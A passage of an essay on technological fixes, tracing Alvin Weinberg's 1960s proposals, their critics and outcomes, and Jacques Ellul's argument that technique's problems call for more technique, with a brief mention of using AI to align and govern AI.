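# Technological fixes and the claim that technique's problems are answered only by more technique

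## What a technological fix is and where the idea came from

A technological fix is a technical remedy for a social problem that requires little or no change in people's attitudes or behaviour. An example is a car that protects a drunk driver in a crash, as opposed to a campaign against drunk driving. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in 1965, while he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal centre for nuclear research in Tennessee, and he meant it as a recommendation. Many later writers have used it as a criticism, for a remedy that treats symptoms and replaces old problems with new ones. Before Weinberg coined the term, the French thinker Jacques Ellul had made a broader charge, that the problems of technique (his word for all methods people rationally adopt for their efficiency) require still more technique.

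### The Watts letters

In August 1965 police in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, treated a Black motorist harshly, and a week of unrest, arson and looting followed before the California National Guard put it down. Two days after the unrest ended, Weinberg wrote to Donald Hornig, President Johnson's special assistant for science and technology, to ask whether some cheap engineering fix could make such riots less likely. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the correspondence in Weinberg's papers. Riots seemed to Weinberg to come at the hottest and most uncomfortable time of the year, so he suggested that the government spend anti-poverty or housing money on air conditioners for slum dwellings. He expected television to help as well. Four days later he put the idea to John McCone, a former CIA director who chaired the inquiry into the riots,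 this time estimating that it would cost $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings, or roughly $270 each. No written reply from either man survives.

Weinberg admitted to Hornig that the idea might seem "cynical or frivolous", and to Emmanuel Mesthene, the philosopher who directed Harvard's Program on Technology and Society, he called it "superficial and possibly heartless". His evidence was thin. Someone had shown him a correlation, from Ellsworth Huntington's work, between hot weather and race riots in India, but even a sound correlation would not show that a cooler flat makes people less angry at the police. In his letter to Hornig, though, Weinberg proposed air conditioners only as a temporary measure, to lower the odds of a riot for long enough that "more profound social changes" could improve matters permanently.

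He went further with Mesthene, adding the intrauterine contraceptive device and the hydrogen bomb to his list of cheap fixes. He asked whether every social problem might have such a fix, so that technology would "make social science obsolete". He called this pushing the theme to its "illogical end", but he also recommended it to Mesthene as a line of research.

### Weinberg's definition and his reasons

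Weinberg introduced the idea to the public in two speeches in 1966. In the April lecture, published as *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he described a fix as a technology that would either eliminate a social problem or change it so that it was easier to resolve. Seven periodicals reprinted the second speech, which he gave in June. The best-known version, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), adds the condition that the fix eliminates the problem "without requiring a change in the individual's social attitudes". Without that condition, nearly any useful invention would count as a fix.

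His other revisions were more cautious. In April he had claimed that technology had solved poverty and war "in a sense" and that the intrauterine device had made population growth "soluble". In the later text he changed these phrases to "in some limited degree" and "much less hopeless". The definition still covers both eliminating a problem, which is a demanding standard, and making it more feasible to resolve, which almost any helpful device does. Johnston gives this looseness as one reason why criticism had so little effect on Weinberg.

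Weinberg used "social engineering" to mean the laws, moral appeals, schooling and organisation through which reformers try to change what people want to do. He preferred technological fixes because they need fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in a socially unacceptable way. A social remedy therefore has to persuade many of them, usually to give up something now for a common benefit later. A technical project depends on far fewer people. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

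In the April lecture, Weinberg also considered how often people must decide. Each scientist decided once whether to work on the bomb, rather than with every new experiment. Weinberg put the intrauterine device first on his list of new fixes for the same reason, because a woman has to decide only once to use it, whereas she has to renew her resolve to take the pill every day.

Weinberg thought technical success was easier to recognise, too. It is clear whether a hydrogen bomb has gone off, but not when a city has been renewed enough. He also doubted that Americans would have worried nearly so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as a neat answer. If he was right, the available solutions influence which problems people take up, and problems without a clear technical answer may get less attention than they deserve.

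Another of Weinberg's reasons for favoring technological fixes was liberty. His longest example is water shortages in places like Southern California, where the social engineer wants people to use less water or live elsewhere, and the technologist wants to make fresh water from the sea with nuclear energy. Weinberg had sympathy for thrift, but he had his technologist ask what right an expert has to tell people to give up green lawns and swimming pools if there is an alternative. A fix takes people's wants as given, which can be respectful or evasive, depending on the want.

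As a laboratory director, Weinberg also had an obvious interest in finding that social problems have engineering answers. The Johnson administration was directing federal effort towards poverty, decaying cities and race relations, and the federal laboratories had physicists and engineers to offer. He ended the essay by urging the government to use its laboratories on social problems, and in 1967 he proposed turning places like Oak Ridge into "socio-technical institutes". His interest is a reason to check his examples closely, but it doesn't refute the argument about decisions.

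### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had told the same story before him. Howard Scott, a self-taught engineer, co-founded the Technical Alliance in 1919 and later led Technocracy Inc., a movement that wanted technical experts to direct industry and society in place of politicians and financiers. Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, found Scott's favourite anecdote in a 1921 newspaper interview. In it, passengers insisted on riding on the open platforms of streetcars, where they could fall off. Companies put up signs, legislators passed ordinances and policemen tried to enforce them, all without effect. Then engineers took over the problem and, in Scott's words, "built cars that didn't have platforms". Scott repeated the story for decades. It gave the engineers somewhat too much credit, since American streetcars had begun to acquire enclosed platforms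 in the 1890s, well before the change was presented as a lesson in government.

He gave other examples, including a factory press that stopped if a worker put a hand in it and a road system with divided highways, gentle curves, sodium lamps and trees set back from the verge. He claimed the roads would cut accidents by more than 90 per cent, where safety campaigns had failed. Marion King Hubbert, the geophysicist who founded Technocracy Inc. with Scott, wrote the movement's study course and made the same point more coldly. Thousands of people crossed the Hudson River every day at 125th Street in New York and almost nobody crossed at 116th. No law required this. People crossed at 125th because the ferry ran from there. Hubbert saw this as a clue to the most fundamental technique of social control.

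The technocrats' examples show a difficulty in the definition. A streetcar without a platform changes what passengers do without the company having to change their minds. The hydrogen bomb, if it works as Weinberg supposed, also changes what governments do without changing their motives. With a crash-proof car, however, the driver can go on as before. In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), Weinberg defined a fix as an "adroit use of technology" with little or no change in social behaviour. That definition fits the car well but his other cases badly, whereas his earlier wording, about attitudes, covers them all.

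How much the technocrats influenced Weinberg is uncertain. Johnston finds no evidence that Weinberg had encountered their literature before he formed his own view. Weinberg had corresponded with Hubbert in 1961, but about energy, and it was Hubbert who later remarked on the likeness. In his 2017 article Johnston is a little more willing to suspect a link, on circumstantial evidence: the movement's pamphlets and meetings reached many American engineers, and a technocracy group had been active since 1933 in Chicago, Weinberg's home city. Whatever the influence, Scott wanted technologists to displace the politicians, whereas Weinberg wanted politicians to choose the problems and pay national laboratories to work on them.

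Richard Meier, a wartime research chemist who became a planner, is a better documented predecessor. He wrote in 1956 that a social problem can often be restated as a scientific or engineering problem that researchers can solve. In December 1966, Weinberg told Meier that this closely matched his current views. Weinberg had already published the essay by then, so Meier's book confirmed his idea and probably did not suggest it.

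Ralph Nader, whose campaign for safer cars was at its height, influenced Weinberg's essay. Weinberg had been struck to hear him say on television that he was "interested in remedies, not causes". In a fan letter of June 1966, Weinberg told Nader that he had first given his talk with "a bit of tongue-in-cheek", but that the logic of the car campaign had persuaded him that technology could replace social engineering far more than he had suspected. Nader replied that such fixes had been around for years, and named the automatic coupler on railway wagons, the stairway railing and the machine guard. The technocrats had used guard rails and machine guards to make the same point.

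All these devices protect people from physical injury in settings an engineer can redesign, and people already want that protection. Poverty, war and riots are harder cases, and Weinberg's argument depends on extending the idea from injuries to problems like these.

### Critics, and what Weinberg conceded

The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer (1975), in *Reflections on Alvin M. Weinberg*, attacked that step. In a passage that Johnston quotes, they accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine as sane measures because these serve values that people already hold. They thought poverty far less tractable, since it also consists in relative deprivation and rising expectations, which more goods do not resolve. They concluded that Weinberg's method confined him mainly to "second-order social problems", those brought on by earlier technological fixes. If they were right, technological fixes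 work best on problems that technology caused. Weinberg's examples only partly support this. He acknowledged that road deaths stem from the widespread use of cars, but he also credited better street lighting with partly solving street crime, which is much older than any technological fix.

Meier's criticism is more persuasive because he shared Weinberg's optimism. By 1969 Weinberg was promoting vast complexes in which nuclear power stations would desalinate water, make fertiliser and supply industry in poor regions. Meier replied that earlier schemes on this pattern had been "dismal failures" because their planners neglected "people problems" such as settlement, law, custom, education, marketing and management. His criticism bears on the claim that a fix needs few decisions. A government may need only one decision to build such a complex, but the complex does no good until thousands of farmers,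 managers and officials change what they do.

From the early 1970s on, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess argued that a technical fix looks reasonable largely because its advocates have framed the problem narrowly enough for it to fit. According to a 2018 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, he also argued that enthusiasm for fixes tends to protect the status quo, including present economic interests. Naess called short-term technical responses to environmental damage "shallow" ecology and proposed a "deep" ecology that would also address social and cultural causes. His objection clearly applies to the Watts letters, where Weinberg listed personal discomfort among the roots of the riots and so made an air conditioner look relevant. It applies less well to the machine guard, because the narrow framing does no harm to the worker whose hands the guard protects.

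Weinberg answered Burns and Studer in 1976. He wrote that social fixes have unforeseen side effects too, and that because they go to the heart of the matter they "have a history of going more awry". He liked to cite Marxism, and in a 1978 talk he spoke of the massive suffering it had brought. His first point is fair, but the second compares the worst social revolutions with fairly modest devices, and some of his own examples in the 1978 talk are evidence against it. He named the interstate highway system as one of America's most far-reaching technological fixes and held it largely responsible for the deterioration of the country's major cities. He also discussed a social measure, the speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which the government had introduced to save oil. It took up drivers' time, for which he said there is no substitute, but by his own estimate it probably also saved 10,000 lives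 a year as a side effect. A few hand-picked cases, however, cannot establish which kind of remedy goes wrong more often.

Weinberg's concessions matter more for the question of escalation than his rebuttals do. In 1966 he wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". In physics, a metastable state survives small disturbances but collapses under a larger one. His example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. He thought it precarious in the short term because an aggressor still had such a large advantage, and in the long term because of the gap between rich and poor nations. A few lines after the statement quoted above, he proposed two more technological fixes for these weaknesses: civil defence for the aggressor's advantage, and nuclear desalting plants, at about $4 billion a year, for the gap between nations.

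Weinberg then conceded nearly all of his critics' points. He agreed that fixes do not reach the heart of the problem, that they create new problems, and that someone has to take social action to put them into effect. Technology would never replace social engineering, he said, but it could give social engineers more options and, above all, "buy time". This is the same argument as in his letter to Hornig, and it is his most defensible claim about fixes, but it depends on someone using the time to address the cause. He pleaded for technologists and social engineers to cooperate, but a fix does not itself make anyone address the cause, and officials in a quieter city may feel less pressure to reform the police.

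By 1978, Weinberg was saying that most fixes remedy only the immediate problem and leave others behind. People then apply further fixes to those, he said, so that "fixes are applied over fixes" and society becomes a patchwork of band-aids. This did not alarm him, and he hoped that small improvements would add up to happier lives.

He worked out what keeping up would involve for nuclear power. The best available estimate put the chance of a meltdown at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that meant one meltdown every 200 years, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 equally safe reactors, a number he believed the world might eventually need, it meant one every two years. Each reactor would have to become a hundred times safer to keep the total risk the same. In this case, the problem left by the fix grows because the fix succeeds and spreads.

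Weinberg thought that managing the risks of nuclear energy would take more than engineering. He expected technical measures to work well against terrorists stealing nuclear material, but not against the spread of weapons to more states, which he thought required new political and institutional arrangements. For safety, he wanted a permanent body of trained people at a few permanent sites, modeled on the Dutch, who had maintained their dikes for about a thousand years.

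### Fixes and solutionism

Critics of digital technology now speak more often of "solutionism" than of technological fixes. The word is older, but the writer Evgeny Morozov popularized it with *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He attacked the habit, which he associated with Silicon Valley, of treating complicated and contested matters as problems of inefficiency, ambiguity or secrecy that software could remove. Sometimes, he argued, the problem was invented to suit the product. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms.

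In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) distinguish techno-fixes from techno-solutionism by how much of social life the remedy is supposed to change. They define a techno-fix as one that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to alter behaviour and leaves social norms unchanged. Their examples include electric cars that replace petrol cars in an otherwise unchanged transport system, and diabetes drugs that people take for obesity without changing how they eat. Techno-solutionism is the more ambitious programme of using technology to remake norms and institutions. Their examples of it include the plan to unite the world through Facebook and proposals to replace human decision-making about an economy with computation. By this test Weinberg was not a solutionist, because he accepted people as they were. The distinction is not always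 easy to maintain over time, since a device that people adopt as a modest fix can alter norms once everybody has it.

Sætra and Selinger also object to critics who make failure part of the definition of a technological fix. They point out that past failures make future failure more likely but do not prove it, and that people with different values may judge the same outcome differently. The historian Thomas Hughes concluded from a set of case studies that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix", a generalisation that allows for exceptions.

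### Three claims in one

The thought that technique's problems are answered only by more technique runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

- **Fixes create new problems.** Every fix leaves behind or brings about some residual problem. A remedy that ended its problem and left nothing comparable in its place would be a counterexample.
- **Only technique can answer these problems.** Ellul's sense of technique includes administration and propaganda as well as machines, which makes this claim much easier to defend than it would be for machines alone. The evidence against it would be a residual problem that people ended by giving something up, or by a change in what they value.
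- **The series does not die out.** Suppose that each fix leaves problems *r* times as serious as the one it treated. After *n* rounds the remaining trouble is *r* to the power *n* times the original. If *r* is one half, ten rounds leave about a thousandth of it. If *r* is 1 the trouble never shrinks, and above 1 it grows. Escalation, in the sense that matters here, means that *r* is 1 or more. Harms of different kinds rarely fit on one scale, so in practice *r* is a matter of judgement.

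Weinberg accepted the first claim as a tendency. He was divided on the second. He said that further fixes could deal with the problems earlier ones left behind, but made an exception for the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected the patching to go on forever and life to improve on balance, which is compatible with an *r* below 1.

The same three claims are relevant to proposals to use AI systems to help align, audit and govern AI. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers or users intend. Auditing it means checking what it can do and whether it behaves as its developers say, which is best done by people who did not build it. Governing AI means making and enforcing rules, from company policies to laws and treaties, about who may build and use such systems and on what conditions.

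## What became of the fixes Weinberg proposed

Sixty years after Weinberg's lectures, we can see how his proposals turned out. For each fix, we can ask whether anyone built it, whether it did what he expected, what problem it left or caused, and whether people answered that problem with more technique, with social measures or not at all. Weinberg gave some of these examples only a sentence or two, so a poor result is not always evidence against a carefully considered plan.

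| Proposal | Did anyone build it? | Did it work? | What problem remained or followed? | What answered that problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrauterine device in India | Yes, from 1965 | The device prevented pregnancy, but the campaign fell far short | Side effects, removals and a high birth rate | Sterilisation, with payments and later force |
| Safer cars | Yes | Yes | Drunk drivers, unworn seat belts, more driving | Laws as well as further devices |
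| Cigarette filters | Yes, before he cited them | No | Smokers drew in more smoke | Mostly taxes, smoking bans and quitting |
| Computers in teaching | Yes | Partly, alongside teachers | Small gains on general tests | No settled answer |
| Electric cars against smog | Yes, decades later | Too late for the smog he described | Dirty air in the meantime | Exhaust devices, which the law required |
| Nuclear desalination | Only on a small scale | Desalination succeeded without reactors | Water too dear for most farming, brine | Partly saving and reusing water |
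| Nuclear agro-industrial complexes | No | Untested | None | Not applicable |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Disputed | A standing risk of nuclear war | More weapons, and treaties |

### The intrauterine device in India

Weinberg's main evidence for the intrauterine device, or IUD, came from India. In July 1965 the Indian government launched a campaign to fit a million women with the Lippes loop, a small plastic IUD, within a year at about 5,000 clinics and hospitals, according to NZPA's wire report *Contraceptive for Indian Women*. The health minister, Sushila Nayar, who had once been Gandhi's physician, had shared his distrust of birth control until a trial changed her mind. Time's *India the Loop Way* reported that only 11 of the 2,839 women who received a loop in 1964 became pregnant, five of them after it was removed. A loop cost one cent to make, and the government expected to be giving away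 five million a year soon. An official committee thought mass use could lower the birth rate from 41 to 25 per thousand by 1977, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Mukerji Committee Report*. In his April 1966 lecture, Weinberg said India hoped to cut births from 20 million a year to 13 million.

The campaign peaked almost at once. *Achievements of Family Planning Programme*, from India's statistics ministry (MOSPI), lists 813,000 IUD insertions in 1965–66, 910,000 the next year and only 459,000 in 1969–70. Even the best year was less than a fifth of the five million Weinberg had mentioned. Official estimates in MOSPI's *Number of Births Averted* put the births prevented by the device at no more than about 330,000 a year in this period, under 5 per cent of the hoped-for reduction of seven million.

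Many women also stopped using the IUD. Clinics inserted about 3.8 million devices in the six years to 1970–71, but the IUD was protecting only about 1.3 million couples in that last year, or one for every three insertions, according to MOSPI's *Couples Currently and Effectively Protected*. Bleeding was a common reason. Doctors followed up 3,188 Indian women fitted with the loop soon after a birth or an abortion. Of these women, 570 bled heavily, and 387 of them had the device removed for that reason.

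These removals undermine Weinberg's argument that the IUD needs only one decision. *Correlates of IUD Termination in a Mass Family Planning Program*, a follow-up study from Taiwan, reports that planners had made the same assumption and expected few women to give up a device that could stay in place for years. In Taiwan and elsewhere, however, most terminations were voluntary removals, usually because of bleeding, headaches or backaches that doctors did not consider serious. An IUD keeps working if a woman does nothing, which is a real advantage over a daily pill, but a woman who has side effects such as bleeding may reconsider her decision.

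The IUD did much better in Taiwan than in India, so the device alone does not explain India's result. *The making of the ‘useless and pathological’ uterus in Taiwan* reports that IUDs accounted for 64 per cent of contraceptive use in the island's family planning campaign between 1964 and 1976. A programme's clinics, follow-up care and reputation, which a cheap device does not supply, also matter.

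India turned to sterilisation. Annual operations rose from 671,000 in 1965–66 to 1.84 million in 1967–68. *Sterilization regret in India* reports that doctors carried out around 8 million sterilisations, most of them forced and most on men, during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties. After that the programme relied on operations on women, and by 2015–16 about 37 per cent of married women relied on one for contraception. *Modern contraceptive use among women in need of family planning in India* attributes the reliance on sterilisation largely to past government policy, and found that long-acting reversible methods, which include the IUD, made up only 3.2 per cent of modern contraceptive use. The IUD has made a modest return. India began offering a copper version just after childbirth in 2010–11, and *One-year continuation of postpartum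 intrauterine contraceptive device* reports that over 2.8 million women chose it in about six years.

When the loop disappointed officials, they kept their demographic target and changed the method. It would be too much to say that the loop's failure caused the coercion, because sterilisation was already growing at the height of the loop campaign, and forced operations on that scale needed a government that had suspended ordinary rights. Sterilisation meets Weinberg's criterion better than the IUD does, since it really does take a single decision. Anyone who wants to reduce the number of decisions people must make has a reason to prefer irreversible methods. During the Emergency, officials often made the one remaining decision for people.

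### Safer cars and risk compensation

Safer cars are Weinberg's strongest example. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Total deaths fell much less, from about 51,000 to about 39,000, because Americans now drive roughly three and a half times as far. The death rate had also been falling for decades before 1966, and better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving explain part of the later fall.

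In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety devices the government required in cars had saved no lives overall. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the devices, but Peltzman compared actual deaths with those he would have expected from earlier trends and found almost no difference. He explained this by risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks, so a driver with a padded dashboard and a seat belt may drive faster. Some of his data fitted this explanation well, showing fewer deaths among people in cars but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal crashes.

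If he was right, safer cars shifted the danger from drivers to people on foot. His argument is weakest in its comparison with earlier trends, because a different estimate of what would have happened without the devices gives a different answer. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had passed seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed, and they found no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly. Risk compensation may still offset part of the benefit of some devices, but a complete offset is hard to reconcile with this result.

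Seat belts also show how much social action a car-safety fix can need. The same agency has credited vehicle technologies with saving more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. But belts work only when worn, and in the early 1980s, long after engineers had developed them, only about one American in seven wore one. States then passed laws requiring belt use, police enforced them, and use rose to about nine in ten.

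A safer car protects a drunk driver more than it protects the people the driver hits. Lerner writes in *Drunken Driving Is a Persistent Problem* that drunk driving still causes more than 11,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that progress has stalled after four decades in which officials mainly asked people not to drink and drive. Congress has since called for new cars to have devices that detect a drunk driver, starting in 2026, once the regulator had picked a technology. These devices are another technical fix, for a problem that safer cars left unsolved. But safer cars did not create that problem, and it is smaller than the one they treated.

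### Cigarette filters

In a 1967 letter that Johnston found in Weinberg's papers, Weinberg cited cigarette filters as a fix plainly easier than persuading people to give up smoking. Most American cigarettes had filters by then. Manufacturers later added tiny holes that diluted the smoke with air, and sold these cigarettes as "light" or low in tar.

Official tar tests used a machine that took one puff of fixed size each minute. But smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so when the smoke is diluted they take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or cover the holes in the filter with their fingers, usually without noticing. Researchers call this compensatory smoking. If a filter halves the tar in each litre of smoke and the smoker inhales twice as many litres, the dose is the same, although the machine records half. Risk compensation in drivers is disputed and its size is uncertain,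 but addiction gives smokers a strong reason to undo the fix.

Filters may even have done harm. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, and found suggestive evidence that ventilated filters had contributed. Light cigarettes also gave worried smokers an alternative to quitting. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from over 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 11 per cent. Nicotine patches and other products helped some smokers quit, but most of the decline came from higher taxes, bans on smoking indoors, health warnings and a change in what people find acceptable. Weinberg had thought this kind of persuasion would be harder than a technological fix.

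### Etzioni and Remp's technological shortcuts

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that critics of such remedies relied too much on conjecture. Newberry's *Technological Fix* summarises his 1968 article, which used street lighting as an example. Critics said that brighter streets merely drive criminals elsewhere. Etzioni replied that crime on the lit street had fallen, while nobody knew where the criminals went. He also denied that societies usually choose between treating a cause and treating a symptom, arguing that they often choose between treating the symptom and doing nothing.

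In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, Etzioni and Remp (1973) examined methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety and gun control for crime. Methadone is a long-acting opioid that holds off withdrawal, and Antabuse makes people ill if they drink. Etzioni and Remp reviewed existing evaluations of each measure rather than running trials, estimated how useful it was likely to be, and considered how far such evaluations could be trusted. They limited themselves to measures that did not need large new resources, psychotherapy, comprehensive planning or a revolution. They indicated that technological handling of such problems may be the answer.

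Their cases fit the idea of a fix only loosely. An alcoholic has to keep choosing to take Antabuse, the same difficulty Weinberg saw in the contraceptive pill. Evidence from a breath analyser keeps drunk drivers off the road only if police stop them and courts punish them. Gun control is a law about a technology. Methadone has the best later record. *Drugs and Drug Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes methadone's success as amply demonstrated, though the treatment remains politically controversial.

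The same article warns that making drug use safer can fail to reduce total harm, which is the harm from each use multiplied by the amount of use. A measure that halves the harm from each use does not reduce the total if it also doubles the amount of use, through new users or existing users taking more. Whether use increases depends on the programme, so the formula alone cannot show whether methadone or any other measure reduces total harm.

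### Teaching machines and electric cars

In his only sentence on teaching, Weinberg said that cheap computers could improve elementary schooling without first improving the teachers. Computers in schools have had mixed results, but programs that track a pupil's mistakes and adjust the next exercise have done well. In 2016, James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher pooled 50 controlled evaluations of such programs and found a median gain of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil to about the 75th percentile. The gains were large on tests written to match the program and much smaller on standardised tests, so part of the effect may be practice at the kind of question the program sets. Schools have mostly used the programs alongside teachers, so the evaluations do not show what happens when the teaching is poor.

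In his April lecture Weinberg also proposed an electric car as a fix for smog. It would have a range of 200 miles, 100 horsepower and lower running costs than a petrol car, and he preferred it to making people pay for "expensive gadgets" that clean the exhaust. Electric cars have since exceeded his specification, using batteries instead of the fuel cells he expected, but they became common only in the last ten years or so, long after the worst of the smog in Los Angeles. Exhaust gadgets had already brought about much of the reduction in smog, above all the catalytic converter, which carmakers fitted from the mid-1970s to meet legal limits. The converter was a technical remedy too, but it needed legislation and cost drivers money, and Weinberg had hoped to avoid both.

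### Fresh water from the sea

Desalination was Weinberg's most detailed forecast. He expected huge nuclear-powered plants within ten to twenty years. The first, for Los Angeles, would produce 150 million gallons a day at about 22 cents per 1,000 gallons. Eventually the price would fall below 10 cents, which farmers could afford.

Weinberg's farm price of 10 cents per 1,000 US gallons was about 2.6 cents per cubic metre. American consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1966, so that is about 27 cents per cubic metre in today's money, and his 22 cents for Los Angeles is nearly 60 cents. Winning bids for large modern desalination plants in Israel and the Gulf have been roughly 30 to 50 cents. These are below his price for cities, though they came decades late, and the lowest are close to his price for farms. Prices are much higher in Southern California, the region he had in mind, where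 the plant at Carlsbad, near San Diego, sells its water for well over $1.50 per cubic metre.

Weinberg expected to distil seawater with very cheap energy, but most new plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. Modern plants use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre in all, compared with a physical minimum for the separation that Weinberg gave as 3 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 gallons, or about 0.8 per cubic metre. At the modern rate, producing 150 million gallons a day takes only about 80 megawatts, so reverse osmosis plants do not each need a giant reactor like the one planned for Los Angeles, which was to generate 1,600 megawatts.

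Cheap energy did not arrive either. Weinberg hoped for electricity at 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 1.5 cents in today's money. At that price, the energy to desalinate a cubic metre of water would cost around 5 cents. At a more realistic 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about 25 cents, which is nearly all of his price for farm water and doesn't include the cost of the plant.

The sponsors of the Los Angeles project abandoned it in 1968 as its estimated cost climbed. The city now uses no more water than it did around 1970, although it has about a million more people. Some of the saving came from higher prices, rationing in droughts and the removal of lawns, and some came from low-flush toilets and better showerheads, which are fixes in Weinberg's sense. Desalination creates problems, chiefly salty waste water and heavy use of electricity, but both seem smaller than a city's shortage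 of drinking water.

### The complexes that nobody built

Nuclear agro-industrial complexes, or "nuplexes", would have combined desalination with farming and industry. Weinberg wanted $4 billion a year for desalting plants, which he estimated would feed ten million more people each year ($400 per person, or about $4,000 today). He assumed farming methods that used water sparingly.

Weinberg and Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, developed the scheme with Israeli and Egyptian engineers, but the Johnson administration did not pursue it, as Johnston recounts. In 1968 Weinberg sent the main presidential candidates a paper calling the complexes the "Apollo of the '70s". He argued that only the federal government could pay for something so expensive and long-term. No government built one, so Meier's objection that the planners had neglected the people who would have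 to run and farm these places was never tested in practice. The scheme did fail one of Weinberg's own tests, since he had claimed that a technical project needs few decisions, and the few people who had to decide on this one rejected it.

### The hydrogen bomb

Weinberg thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war. In his April lecture he said that a leader who ordered an attack would have perhaps a 50 per cent chance of being killed himself, and that this fear would restrain him. In the 1990s he claimed that the bomb had made the end of the Cold War possible.

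There is a serious case for this, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba. Great powers with as much to quarrel over had often gone to war before. But the absence of a war does not show what prevented it, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to find out. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and both superpowers' satisfaction with what they had won, would have kept the peace anyway.

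The long peace is also weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year. The chance of eighty years without one is then 0.99 to the power 80, or about 45 per cent, so the record would be unremarkable. But the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years would be 63 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, eighty years of peace rule out only yearly risks above about 3.7 per cent.

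Weinberg did not trust this peace either, and he added two more fixes, civil defence and desalination, so his own example shows escalation. Civil defence fits poorly with his account of why the bomb works. If leaders hold back because they expect to die, a shelter that lets them survive weakens that restraint. A rival may also take a shelter programme as preparation for an attack and build more warheads in response. Weinberg's laboratory studied civil defence from 1964, under the physicist Eugene Wigner, and hired sociologists to help. But the United States never built shelters for most of its people.

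Weinberg suggested, for example, that Arab states would have less reason to attack Israel's Jordan River works if Israel had a desalting plant in reserve. Israel now gets most of its household water from the sea but has kept fighting wars, because water was never their main cause. Weinberg also wanted to run the plants on breeder reactors, which produce plutonium that can be used to make bombs. Plants meant to steady the nuclear peace would therefore have put material for nuclear weapons in what he called the "troubled world", where it would have needed guarding.

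The superpowers responded to the bomb's instability partly with more technique, including submarines that could survive a first strike and retaliate. They also negotiated. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, for fear that defences would drive each side to build more missiles. Later treaties helped reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. These agreements have proved no more permanent than the technical fixes. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

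## Ellul's argument that technique's problems call for more technique

Weinberg conceded that people apply fixes on top of fixes, but he thought they could live with this. Jacques Ellul, a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian, had reached a darker conclusion a decade earlier in *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), translated into English as *The Technological Society* (1964). He defined a technique as having "absolute efficiency" for its stage of development, a test that a filing system, an advertising campaign or a police procedure can meet as well as a machine. His claim that technique's problems call for more technique comes at the end of a longer argument that technique grows without anyone directing it.

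### How technique grows

Ellul called this growth self-augmentation because it comes from many small improvements that almost any trained person could have made, and nobody plans the total. He admitted that the word seems wrong, since thousands of technicians plainly do the work. His evidence was atomic research, which by 1939 had reached nearly the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, France and the United States. He thought the Americans pulled ahead because war and shortages held the others back.

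One technique also makes others possible. The internal-combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. Military staffs devised operational research, the mathematical study of decisions, and managers soon found that it suited almost any decision. Techniques combine as well. In Ellul's view, modern propaganda resulted necessarily from new methods in communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government.

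Ellul summed up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that "in a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible", so it stops or retreats only when a whole society collapses. The second is that technical progress tends to grow geometrically, multiplying at each step rather than adding. Both laws apply to technique as a whole, though he accepted that any single technique may run into a barrier.

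Ellul argues that technique grows geometrically because more techniques allow more combinations. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of pairs grows quickly but not geometrically. If any number of techniques can combine, however, each new one doubles the number of possible combinations, which is geometric growth. Most combinations are useless, so this count is only an upper limit on how many inventions people will make.

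Ellul also wrote that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. This could not continue for long, because if one person in a thousand does such work, ten more doublings would take in the whole population. Ellul granted that machines could not multiply without limit and said that another century of progress would be enough for his argument, but a century at his rate is ten doublings. He also underestimated growth at least once. In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul (1990) recalled that in 1977 he had expected computers to level off once they were fast enough, but scientists had since found that they needed machines a thousand times more powerful.

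### From the kitchen sink to the river

Ellul wrote in 1954 that as technique develops, it "poses primarily technical problems which consequently can be resolved only by technique". His best-known example begins with the waste disposer, which makes housework easier by grinding up food scraps and washing them down the sink. The scraps end up in the river, where bacteria use up a great deal of oxygen breaking them down. People who want to drink from the river then have to find a way to purify it, and Ellul asked how anyone was to put oxygen back into a river.

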